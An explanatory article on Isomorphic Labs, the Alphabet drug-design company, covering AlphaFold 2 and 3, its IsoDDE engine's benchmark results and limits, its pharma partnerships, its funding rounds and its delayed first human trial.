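# Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company built on AlphaFold

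## What Isomorphic Labs is and the problem it works on

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that designs medicines with artificial intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded it in 2021 under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Its aim was to build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By late November 2026 the company had raised $7.7 billion in three announced funding rounds but had not yet tested any drug of its own in people. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results for its cancer and immunology programmes in preclinical testing, the laboratory and animal work that comes before human trials.

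### From a target to a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to one particular molecule in the body, called the drug's target, and changing what it does. The target is usually a protein. A molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand. Most pills contain small-molecule ligands, which have a few dozen atoms each and can pass through the gut wall and often into cells.

One example is the breast cancer drug ribociclib, sold as Kisqali, whose inventors include Isomorphic's chief scientific officer, Miles Congreve. It targets CDK4 and CDK6, two closely related enzymes that push cells to divide. Each enzyme has a pocket that normally holds ATP, a molecule it needs to work. Ribociclib blocks ATP from entering that pocket, so the cell stops dividing.

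A ligand of this kind repeatedly binds to its target and comes off again, so its effect depends on the share of target molecules it occupies at any moment. Chemists express this binding affinity with a dissociation constant *K*, the concentration of free drug at which half the target molecules have a ligand attached. At a concentration *L*, the occupied share is *L* / (*L* + *K*). Suppose the blood carries 10 nanomoles of a drug per litre. If *K* is also 10, the drug occupies half its target. If *K* is 1,000, it occupies about 1%, which is probably too little to help the patient, though the drug may still cause side effects. Affinity is hard to calculate largely because a tenfold change in *K* corresponds to an energy difference of only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, roughly what a single hydrogen bond can contribute.

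A drug project starts with the choice of a target protein. Biologists need some reason to believe that blocking or activating it would help patients. Chemists then look for "hits", molecules that bind to the target even weakly, traditionally by testing large collections of compounds in the laboratory. Hits are almost never good drugs, so the chemists make and test many altered versions to find one that binds more tightly, binds less to other proteins and lasts long enough in the body to be useful. The resulting drug candidate goes through safety tests in animals and then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for the first signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests whether it works in large groups. A regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

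According to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs Announces First Phase of Management Team*, a press release from the company, studies estimate that bringing a drug to market costs more than $2.5 billion and takes close to a decade, and the FDA approves only about 12% of the drugs that enter trials. Isomorphic has an interest in making the existing process look bad, but these figures are in line with common industry estimates. Cost estimates this high typically include spending on failed drugs in the cost of each approved one. At a 12% approval rate, a firm has to take about eight candidates into trials for each one that reaches patients.

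In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Isomorphic Labs said the industry takes an average of six years to get from identifying a target to finding a candidate, and that AI could cut this to months. The six-year figure is hard to reconcile with the decade in the press release, because it would leave only about four years for animal tests, three phases of trials and regulatory review. The two figures probably start from different points. The time the company describes saving comes before trials begin, so a faster search would bring candidates to Phase 1 sooner but would not by itself improve the 12%. That would require better candidates. Isomorphic expects its candidates to be better, but only trials can test whether they are.

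There is also a limit on how much better molecules can help. The company told the same committee that new drugs with support from human genetics are over 2.5 times more likely to succeed in trials. Genetic support is evidence about the target, showing that people who carry a variant of the relevant gene have more or less of the disease. So a drug's success depends a good deal on the choice of target, which comes before any design work, and a perfect molecule for the wrong target still fails. Congreve, who has helped design 29 drugs that reached clinical evaluation, says in Isomorphic Labs' *Meet the people leading Iso* that "we get things wrong more times than we get them right."

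### What AlphaFold 2 did

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small chemical units of twenty standard kinds, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape determines where the pockets are and therefore what can bind. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape is much harder. The standard methods are to grow crystals of the protein and scatter X-rays off them, or to freeze the protein and photograph it with an electron microscope. This work needs expensive equipment and can take years of trial and error (9to5Google, 2021). For about fifty years, researchers had tried to compute the shape from the sequence instead.

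AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, largely succeeded at predicting protein structures. DeepMind trained it on experimentally determined structures from a public archive. Given a new protein, the system first collects the sequences of related proteins from other species, which carry indirect evidence about the fold. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change at one needs a matching change at the other. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns it has learned from known structures to produce coordinates for the atoms, then refines the result by processing it several more times. Each part of the output comes with a confidence score, which is useful because many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape.

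The evidence that this worked came from a blind competition, held every two years, in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. For most of the proteins in the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 came close to the experimental answer. In its founding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2021) described the system as a recognised solution to protein folding, with "atomic-level accuracy". That description is fair for single proteins that fold into a well-defined structure, but AlphaFold 2 doesn't explain how a chain folds into its final shape or how that shape changes while the protein is working.

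DeepMind then gave most of it away. TechNewsLit noted at the time of Isomorphic's launch that the source code was public and that anyone could reach the database of predicted structures through the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database has since grown to over 200 million predictions, covering nearly every protein known to science, and by December 2025 more than 3.3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used it. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work at DeepMind, shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for protein structure prediction. (Jumper has since left for the AI company Anthropic.)

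AlphaFold's openness made it famous, but it also gave every rival drug company the same predictions. Any advantage Isomorphic has must therefore come from what it has built since.

### Why a shape is not a drug

Isomorphic Labs acknowledges on its website that "a structure prediction is not a medicine." It explains that a medicine has to act on its target, avoid similar molecules and safely change the course of a disease.

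AlphaFold 2 can predict the shape of CDK4, the protein ribociclib targets, but not with the drug in its pocket. Pockets often change shape when a ligand binds, and some are hardly visible until then. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic released together in 2024, does predict where the ligand sits. But a chemist can't tell from the position alone how tightly the molecule binds, and the arithmetic above shows how much depends on that.

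A drug's effects on other proteins matter too. CDK4 belongs to a family of about 500 human enzymes, the kinases, and nearly all of them have a very similar ATP pocket. A drug that blocked all of them would be poisonous. Some of a drug's effects also have little to do with its intended target. Ribociclib can delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which nobody could have predicted from the structure of CDK4, so doctors monitor patients' ECGs during treatment.

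All these questions concern a molecule that somebody has already thought of, but most possible molecules have never been considered. In *An engine built for the scale of the problem*, Isomorphic Labs cites an estimate of about 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. Max Jaderberg, the company's president, points out that even accurate predictions for a billion molecules would cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, about one part in 10⁵¹ by that estimate. The company therefore needs both a good predictor and a way to propose molecules worth running it on. It tries to combine the two in the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a set of models that it keeps private.

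### The founding, the name and the mission

Isomorphic Labs Limited was incorporated on 24 February 2021, a few months after the blind test that established AlphaFold 2's reputation. The public heard about it in November. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, described a for-profit venture that Hassabis would lead "in its initial phase" while remaining chief executive of DeepMind. The company credits Hassabis as its sole founder, but Pratty (2026), in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*, calls it the brainchild of Hassabis and Colin Murdoch, who was DeepMind's chief business officer and became Isomorphic's president.

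The name comes from mathematics, where two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be matched one to one in a way that preserves the relations among them. Hassabis wrote in the announcement that biology can be thought of as an information processing system, and that there may therefore be "an isomorphic mapping" between biology and information science. Nobody has demonstrated such a mapping, and Hassabis conceded that biology is probably too messy for a neat set of equations. In practice, the company is betting on the weaker and more plausible idea that machine learning can find usable regularities in biology where equations fail, as it did with protein folding.

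The company's stated aim has grown. In 2021 Hassabis hoped to speed up drug discovery and ultimately to find cures for "some of humanity's most devastating diseases". The company now says its mission is to "solve all disease", usually preceded by "one day", and it told the parliamentary committee that this had been the mission from the start. It has given no date and has not specified whether solving a disease means curing it, preventing it or making it tolerable through treatment, so the phrase is better read as an ambition than as a forecast anyone could check.

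### Ownership, offices and leadership

Isomorphic is a sister company of DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind when it merged with Google's other main AI group in 2023. Alphabet's *ITEM 1. BUSINESS*, the opening part of its annual report for 2025, places Isomorphic among the "Other Bets", Alphabet's ventures outside Google, together with the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Legal records show that Isomorphic's parent has stayed close. Companies House's *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED (13223825)*, the entry in the UK's official company register, lists two directors, neither of them Hassabis or Jaderberg. Both have been in office since the day of incorporation, one with an address at Google's headquarters in California and the other in Dublin.

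Alphabet's current stake in the company is harder to establish. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a digest of the register from December 2025, lists Alphabet as the only "person with significant control", a legal category that starts at more than 25% of the shares or votes. Two large funding rounds followed in 2026, each with outside investors and more money from Alphabet. Alphabet may well have kept a majority, but the company's announcements do not state its share. Outsiders cannot estimate that share from the sums invested because the company declined to disclose its valuation, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) noted.

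Isomorphic Labs has its headquarters in King's Cross, London. A second office, in Lausanne, Switzerland, dates from December 2022, and a third opened in June 2025 in Kendall Square, the biotechnology district of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Isomorphic Labs (2025) reported over 300 staff across the three sites in November 2025. The UK company's accounts showed 125 employees for 2024, up from 71 in 2023, though the accounts and the November figure may not cover the same offices.

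Jaderberg succeeded Murdoch as president on 1 January 2026 and runs the business day to day; Murdoch stayed on as an adviser. Jaderberg is a machine-learning researcher who led a team at DeepMind and worked there on AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. He then joined Isomorphic's founding team as head of AI. The managers with pharmaceutical experience are Congreve and Ben Wolf, a physician who became chief medical officer when the American office opened.

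Hassabis took the job of chief executive for an "initial phase" and still holds it. For nearly five years he was also chief executive of DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 he gave up that title to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic, as he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory's daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis would spend more time at Isomorphic.

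## How AlphaFold 3 and the company's drug design engine work

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA, metal ions and drugs. Isomorphic has since built a more accurate system, IsoDDE, but has not explained how it works. AlphaFold 3 is therefore the company's most recent model whose full workings are public.

### How AlphaFold 3 turns a list of molecules into a structure

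*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's inputs. The user lists the molecules in the complex, entering each protein as its amino acid sequence and each small molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that records which atoms bond to which. Aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. The user does not have to supply the protein's shape or the location of the pocket.

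AlphaFold 3 divides its input into tokens, one for each amino acid and one for each atom of the ligand, and sets up a table with a cell for every pair of tokens. A protein of 300 amino acids with a 30-atom drug makes 330 tokens, and therefore 108,900 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers, which come to encode how the two tokens are positioned relative to each other. Like AlphaFold 2, the program collects the sequences of related proteins from other species, but a small module feeds that evidence into the table early on, and the later stages use only the result.

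The Pairformer, the main part of the network, then passes the table through 48 successive blocks, each of which updates the cells based on one another. The updates work on triangles of tokens because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

A diffusion module, which works on the same principle as many AI image generators, then produces the atomic positions. During training, the developers took known structures, shifted the atoms at random and trained the module to recover the true positions. The module learned local chemistry, such as bond lengths and angles, from small shifts and the overall arrangement from large ones. To make a prediction, it starts from a random cloud of atoms and repeatedly removes some of the noise, using the table as a guide, until a structure remains.

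A different random start gives a different structure. Abramson and colleagues normally generated 25 structures for each complex and kept the one with the highest confidence score. Another part of the network computes these scores by estimating the likely error in each atom's position and in the distances between parts. Users need the scores because a diffusion model produces well-defined bonds and angles even where the overall prediction is little better than a guess. It can also give a definite shape to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape in reality. The team reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which show such stretches as long, loose loops, to the training data.

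### Results and known faults in 2024

The main test for drug design was PoseBusters, a set of 428 experimental protein–ligand structures released since 2021. The team trained a separate copy of the model on structures from before October 2019, so that none of the test structures were in its training data. They lined up each predicted pocket with the real one and counted the prediction as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions was within 2 ångströms, slightly more than the length of a typical carbon–carbon bond.

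AlphaFold 3 placed about 76% of the ligands correctly, compared with about 52% for Vina, a widely used docking program that searches for the best fit between a ligand and a given protein structure. Vina started from the protein's experimental structure, with the pocket already in the right shape. This gave it an unfair advantage, because a chemist working on a new drug would not have that structure.

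The paper reports several faults in the model. About 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions had the wrong chirality, meaning that part of the molecule was predicted as its mirror image. This is a serious error in drug design because the mirror-image molecule may not fit the pocket at all. Some predictions also had overlapping atoms. For antibodies, accuracy was still rising when the team generated candidates from 1,000 random starts, so good predictions take a lot of computation.

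AlphaFold 3 predicts static shapes, and running it repeatedly does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. For example, cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins, is open when empty and closed when certain drugs bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

### The gap on unfamiliar molecules

Splitting the data by date does not exclude new structures that closely resemble old ones. A kinase inhibitor from 2022, for example, may sit in the same pocket and the same position as dozens of earlier ones. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, that measures how much this resemblance matters. The benchmark compares each of 2,600 protein–ligand systems released between October 2021 and January 2025 with the structures available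 before the models' training cut-off. Its similarity score multiplies the share of the pocket that lines up with a pocket in the training data by the overlap between the two ligands in shape and chemical features, so the score is high only when a similar ligand sits in a similar way in a similar pocket.

The benchmark also sets a stricter standard for a correct pose. The ligand still has to be within 2 ångströms of its real position, but the distances between ligand and protein atoms also have to match the real ones, with a score above 0.8 out of 1. About 8% of all predictions met the older standard but failed the new one because the ligand was in the right place but the pocket around it was wrong.

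AlphaFold 3 and three similar models all did worse as the cases became less familiar. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that such models "largely memorize" ligand poses, and two of their comparisons support this. When they gave a physics-based docking program the correct shape of each protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the models' decline is not simply due to harder chemistry. A crude method that copied the position of the most similar ligand in the training data came fairly close to AlphaFold 3 on the familiar cases. The models usually found the right pocket but often misjudged how a new ligand sits inside it.

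This probably explains much of the PoseBusters result, since 87% of the complexes in that set score above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data. Averages over the full Runs N' Poses benchmark have the same weakness, because three quarters of its ligands also score above 50. The technical report on a competing model, *Pearl* (2025), gives success rates on the full benchmark of 85.2% for Pearl and 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, using a looser standard that doesn't check the fit between ligand and pocket. But Walters points out in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that Pearl and an early version of OpenFold3, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3, still performed poorly on complexes unlike their training data.

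More data of the same kind may not fix this. Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had over 25,000 more archive entries available for training than its predecessor, Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on unfamiliar cases.

These models can still be useful on a well-studied target. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on 557 ligands of a coronavirus protein, and each model placed more than half of them within 2 ångströms. But crystallographers already knew the protein's binding pocket well, and drug companies often want a new kind of molecule or a target that nobody has managed to drug before.

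### What IsoDDE adds

Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on 10 February 2026 with a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. Like AlphaFold 3, the engine predicts structures, but it also estimates binding affinity and searches proteins for pockets. The table below gives the report's main scores, taken from Clinical Laboratory International's article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

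| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, least familiar group | Correct poses | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| FoldBench, protein–ligand | Correct predictions | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| FoldBench, antibody–antigen | Correct predictions | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| 334 new antibody–antigen complexes | High-quality predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
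| FEP+ 4, affinity | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | Physics-based method: 0.78 |
| OpenFE, affinity | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | Physics-based method: 0.72 |
| CASP16, affinity | Correlation with experiment | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets | Precision–recall score (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding hidden pockets | Precision–recall score | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

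The Runs N' Poses result matters most for new drugs because it covers the cases with similarity scores of 20 or below, where AlphaFold 3 was weakest. That group is small, and *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), which tests a way of improving open models, used 90 ligands from it. In a group of that size, the gap between IsoDDE and AlphaFold 3 would be 24 ligands, too many to be explained by chance.

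IsoDDE still got half of these cases wrong, and a chemist needs to know which half. Confidence scores are meant to show this, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that in AlphaFold 3 and similar models, the top-ranked pose was usually not much better than one picked at random from the 25. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examined another possible guide, how closely the 25 poses agree with one another, across more than 13,000 sets of predictions. Outsiders do not know how reliable IsoDDE's own confidence scores are.

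IsoDDE was also tested on antibodies, large proteins that the immune system makes to bind a particular target, or antigen. Many modern drugs are antibodies, but they are hard to model because the loops that bind the target vary greatly from one antibody to the next. The company counted a prediction as high quality if it scored above 0.8 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for how well two proteins fit together. With 1,000 random starts, IsoDDE's success rate rose from 39% to 59%. Isomorphic Labs advertises a 19.8-fold improvement over Boltz-2 on this test, but the ratio is that large mainly because Boltz-2 got almost nothing right. The gap was much smaller on the most variable loop alone, where IsoDDE came within 2 ångströms in 70% of cases, AlphaFold 3 in 58% and Boltz-2 in 43%.

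### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

Affinity prediction is the larger change from AlphaFold 3. The standard accurate method is free-energy perturbation (FEP), a simulation that gradually turns one molecule into another, both in the protein's pocket and in water, and calculates the difference in their binding energies. FEP takes a lot of computing time and normally needs an experimental structure of the target, while IsoDDE doesn't need a lot of computing time or an experimental structure.

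A drug's binding energy, Δ*G*, is related to its affinity by Δ*G* = *RT* ln *K*, where *K* is the dissociation constant in moles per litre, *R* the gas constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature, *RT* is about 0.593 kilocalories per mole, so a drug with an expected *K* of 10 nanomoles per litre has an expected binding energy of 0.593 × ln(10⁻⁸), or about −10.9 kilocalories per mole. If the true binding energy is 1 kilocalorie per mole weaker, at −9.9, the true *K* is larger by a factor of e^(1/0.593), or about 5.4, which gives 54 nanomoles per litre. At a concentration of 10 nanomoles per litre, the drug would then occupy about 16% of its target instead of the expected 50%.

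The published scores are correlations, which do not directly measure the size of the errors in predicted binding energy. A model that overestimated every binding energy by 2 kilocalories per mole would still have a perfect correlation. Its predictions would be good enough to choose the best molecule in a set but not to work out a dose.

As a rough calculation for FEP+ 4, if the true energies had a standard deviation of 1.5 kilocalories per mole, a correlation of 0.78 would leave a typical error of about 0.94 after the best possible rescaling, and 0.85 would leave about 0.79. These errors correspond to being off by a factor of about five and about four in *K*, respectively. The OpenFE scores are practically tied. The main benefit over physics-based methods is therefore getting similar accuracy quickly and without an experimental structure, which lets chemists compare far more molecules. The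 company's CASP16 score was probably not a blind result, unlike those of the competition's entrants, because it came after the competition took place in 2024.

### The hidden pocket on cereblon

A cryptic pocket, which exists only while a ligand holds it open, can give chemists a way to drug a target that seemed undruggable. The company's main example is cereblon, the protein whose open shape AlphaFold 3 failed to predict. According to Isomorphic Labs, chemists believed for 15 years that there was one main way to drug it, through the pocket that binds thalidomide. In 2026, Dippon and colleagues reported experiments that revealed a second, cryptic pocket elsewhere on the protein.

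IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's amino acid sequence alone. When the company supplied the two ligands, the model placed lenalidomide, a cancer drug related to thalidomide, within 0.12 ångströms of its true position, and the ligand for the new pocket within 0.33 ångströms. The lenalidomide result isn't much of a test, since structures of that drug bound to cereblon have been public for years. The new pocket is better evidence, but the company ran the test after the discovery and chose which example to publish. IsoDDE usually does badly on hidden pockets, with an average score of only 0.17 out of 1, so its success with cereblon is unusual.

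### From prediction to design

All of these tests start with a molecule or protein that someone else has chosen. To design a drug, Isomorphic runs its models in a loop. According to the company's *Our Tech*, generative models propose molecules, predictive models estimate their properties, and the system refines the more promising designs. The company's *Using bespoke AI models to power drug design* explains that chemists might also start with a hypothesis about how a small molecule binds to a protein, run a series of structure predictions and alter the molecule on the computer.

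Generalisation matters more in this loop than it would if chemists only used the models to check their own ideas. A search for the highest predicted score tends to pick molecules whose scores are mistakenly high. Suppose 10,000 candidates all bind equally well, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 kilocalorie per mole. On average, the top-scoring candidate's predicted binding will be too strong by almost 4 kilocalories per mole, or a factor of more than 600 in *K*, and refining that molecule further would waste time. Real candidates do differ, and a good predictor will find some of the better ones, but the danger grows as the search moves away from familiar chemistry and the errors get larger.

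Laboratory measurements are the way to catch such mistakes. Morehead, who works on benchmarks for these systems, called them the "ultimate litmus test" in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* and noted that Isomorphic had not yet discussed any for the new model. Morehead also noted that the company had reported nothing on RNA or DNA, which AlphaFold 3 can handle.

### What might explain the improvement

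Isomorphic ran the IsoDDE tests itself and has released neither the model nor the method, so nobody outside the company can repeat them. Specialists have still taken the results seriously. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, a reprint of a *Nature* article. He thinks its accuracy on unfamiliar molecules suggests that the company must have done something new.

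Diego del Alamo, a computational structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, suggested that private data may have helped. Isomorphic had tried extensively to form partnerships with drug companies, which could have given it access to their private structures. Nobody outside the company knows how much any extra data helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because the Boltz team was finding plenty of room for improvement with public data. Jaderberg credits a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, which doesn't settle how much private data mattered.

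IsoDDE's training data affects how to read its 50% result on Runs N' Poses. The benchmark measures each case's similarity to structures in the public archive, but drug companies hold many structures outside it. If IsoDDE had trained on some of those, a case that counts as unfamiliar could have a close match in its training data, and the score would overstate its ability to generalise. Jaderberg told *Nature* that the company has versions of IsoDDE other than the one in the report, which use other data sources and include versions for work with partners. This makes the problem less likely, though the company also tries to license data and has not published a list of the tested version's training data.

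If Corso is right, open models should be able to catch up. In July 2026 Aureka AI Research released one called OpenDDE. Its technical report, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), claims "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy" but also mentions a "remaining gap". On FoldBench's antibody set, OpenDDE scored 70.0%, close to the 75.6% that Isomorphic reported for IsoDDE. OpenDDE predicts structures but is not yet a full drug-discovery system. Its developers present affinity prediction and molecule design as future additions.

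OpenDDE does much worse on unfamiliar small molecules. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, it correctly placed 15.6% of the 90 ligands in the hardest Runs N' Poses group, compared with 28.9% for AlphaFold 3. Two other open models, ESMFold2 and Protenix, also scored below AlphaFold 3. The paper's method improved all three, but the best of them only matched AlphaFold 3. These results date from September 2026, seven months after Isomorphic reported 50%.

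## Partnerships, investment and progress towards human trials

Isomorphic expects to earn money from its design engine in two ways. It designs molecules for larger drug companies, which pay more as each programme advances, and it develops drugs of its own, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company aimed to license its own drugs to other firms after early-stage trials. Licensing would spare it the cost of Phase 3, usually the most expensive stage. A drug with good early results in patients also sells for far more than an untested design. So far, investors have put in far more than partners are known to have paid.

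### The deals with drug companies

In agreements of this kind, the drug company usually makes a fixed upfront payment. It then owes milestone payments if a programme reaches agreed stages, such as a first human trial or an approval, and royalties (a share of sales) if the drug reaches the market.

Isomorphic announced its first two partnerships, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024. Both were for small-molecule drugs. The Novartis agreement covered three targets and the Lilly agreement several, all undisclosed. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Isomorphic Labs Ltd.'* puts the two deals together at $3 billion. The upfront payments are 2.75% of that total, and the rest depends on success. The newsletter Analytics Drift gives Lilly's maximum milestone payments as $1.7 billion, which would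 leave about $1.2 billion from Novartis.

Isomorphic would collect the full $3 billion only if every programme reached every milestone. If the whole $2.9 billion in milestone payments were due on approval and every programme entered trials, the expected payment would be around $350 million at the industry's approval rate of about 12%. Real contracts also include smaller payments at earlier stages that programmes are more likely to reach, which raises the expected payment, but some programmes will never enter trials, which lowers it.

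In February 2025, Novartis expanded its agreement to add up to three more programmes. Johnson & Johnson signed a deal in January 2026 that covers multiple targets and several types of medicine, not only small molecules.

The newest partner is Merck & Co., the American company known as MSD outside the United States and Canada. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) set out the terms on 19 November. The deal covers small molecules against a single cancer target. Isomorphic will supply the molecular designs, and MSD will handle everything after that, from animal tests to manufacturing and sales. MSD will pay an undisclosed sum upfront, plus milestone payments and tiered royalties, whose rate depends on sales. Isomorphic can choose to take on more of the risk by paying part of the development costs in return for higher royalties.

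MSD will also provide data sets for the design engine to run on. Researchers outside the company have wondered whether partners' private data explains IsoDDE's accuracy. The agreement confirms that at least one partner is sharing data, but it came nine months after Isomorphic published its benchmark scores, so it can't explain those scores.

Drug companies' willingness to pay Isomorphic is some evidence that its predictions are useful, because they can try a model on their own unpublished molecules, which nobody else can do with IsoDDE. The Novartis extension is better evidence than the original deals because Novartis had by then worked with Isomorphic for a year. But the known sums are small for companies of this size. Lilly's upfront payment was about half of one percent of the more than $9 billion it spent on research and development in 2023, and a company can sensibly spend that much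 on a technology it thinks will probably disappoint.

The deals are also not evidence that the molecules will work in people, since no partner had any human data when it signed. Isomorphic Labs says its work with partners is producing positive preclinical results, but it gave no data in its announcement and did not say how many partnered programmes had produced a candidate ready for trials.

### Three funding rounds

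Isomorphic raised its first outside investment in March 2025, a $600 million round led by the New York venture firm Thrive Capital. It planned to improve its AI tools and move its drugs towards clinical testing, according to GZERO Media's *Meet Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that aims to cure you*.

Thrive also led the second round, of $2.1 billion, in May 2026. Alphabet invested again, and the new investors included state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Isomorphic Labs said it would use the money to develop IsoDDE further, hire staff and bring more drug programmes closer to trials. The round was the second-largest venture round in biotechnology, after the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022, according to BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026).

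The round was unusually large for a company at this stage. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told BioSpace that over the previous two years investors had pushed AI drug developers away from "platform promises" and towards "clinical specificity", meaning particular drugs in particular trials. Isomorphic had not disclosed any molecules. BioSpace attributed the exception to Alphabet's backing and DeepMind's reputation.

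Six months later, on 17 November 2026, Isomorphic announced that it had raised another $5 billion, more than Altos had raised. The venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and all the existing investors took part. Technology shares were falling sharply at the time, but Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, wrote that investors in Isomorphic appeared "unfazed" and that its two rounds were the biggest in biotech that year.

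Some of the stated purposes were familiar, such as improving IsoDDE and advancing drug candidates. More interestingly, the company also wants to build the staff and systems needed to run clinical trials, and to work with partners on the mechanisms of disease. The work on disease mechanisms addresses a weakness in the original plan, which depended on others to choose the right targets. Dina (2026) reported in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* that Hassabis also told Bloomberg the company would expand into "pretty much all modalities", meaning types of drug, including large biological molecules.

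Isomorphic has not disclosed its valuation. Shortly before the round closed, Bloomberg reported talks at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026). If that was the final valuation, new and existing investors together bought 9% or 10% of the company for their $5 billion, depending on whether the valuation included the new money.

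That price makes sense only if Isomorphic does much better than an ordinary drug company. At the industry's estimated cost of $2.5 billion for each approved drug, the $7.7 billion it has raised would pay for about three. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the aim was "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year", but did not say whether he meant approved drugs or candidates. Hundreds of approvals a year would be several times the recent FDA total of around 50 new drugs a year from all companies combined. Two hundred candidates a year would produce about 24 approvals at the current success rate, still far more than any single company manages today.

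The total is also more than independent investors have committed. Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cited reports that Alphabet had supplied a large part of the May round, and Isomorphic described Alphabet's investment in November as "significant". Two of the other investors, GV and CapitalG, are Alphabet funds. Alphabet has reasons to support Isomorphic that outside investors don't, including wanting to keep Hassabis. Investment by Greenoaks and Sequoia is better evidence of Isomorphic's prospects, but venture firms expect many of their investments to fail and make their returns on the few that do very well. They could reasonably pay this price even if they thought Isomorphic would probably fall short of its plans.

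### The date of the first trial

In early 2025 Hassabis said that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. That July, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said in an interview that it was hiring staff for human trials and added, "We're getting very close" (quoted in Health Tech World's *Isomorphic Labs nears first trials of AI drugs*). No trial had begun by the end of the year, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis gave a new target of the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described this as a delay.

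The new target now looks doubtful as well. In early November 2026 Max Jaderberg, Murdoch's successor, said the work was still preclinical and the company was in its "first innings". Two weeks later Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated date, but said the company was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027. Those submissions are probably requests for permission to start trials. In the United States, a company can normally begin 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, so a first dose in late December was still possible. By early December Isomorphic had not announced a first dose or named the drug it would test first.

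A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development, but it matters more here because speed is a large part of the company's case. IsoDDE may well be able to search for new molecules on a computer in days, as Jaderberg wrote in September 2026. But chemists still have to make the molecules, and regulators usually require months of toxicity studies in animals and a reliable way of manufacturing the drug for human use. Faster computing does little to shorten those steps. If design takes days and the rest takes years, even faster design will barely change when patients get the drug.

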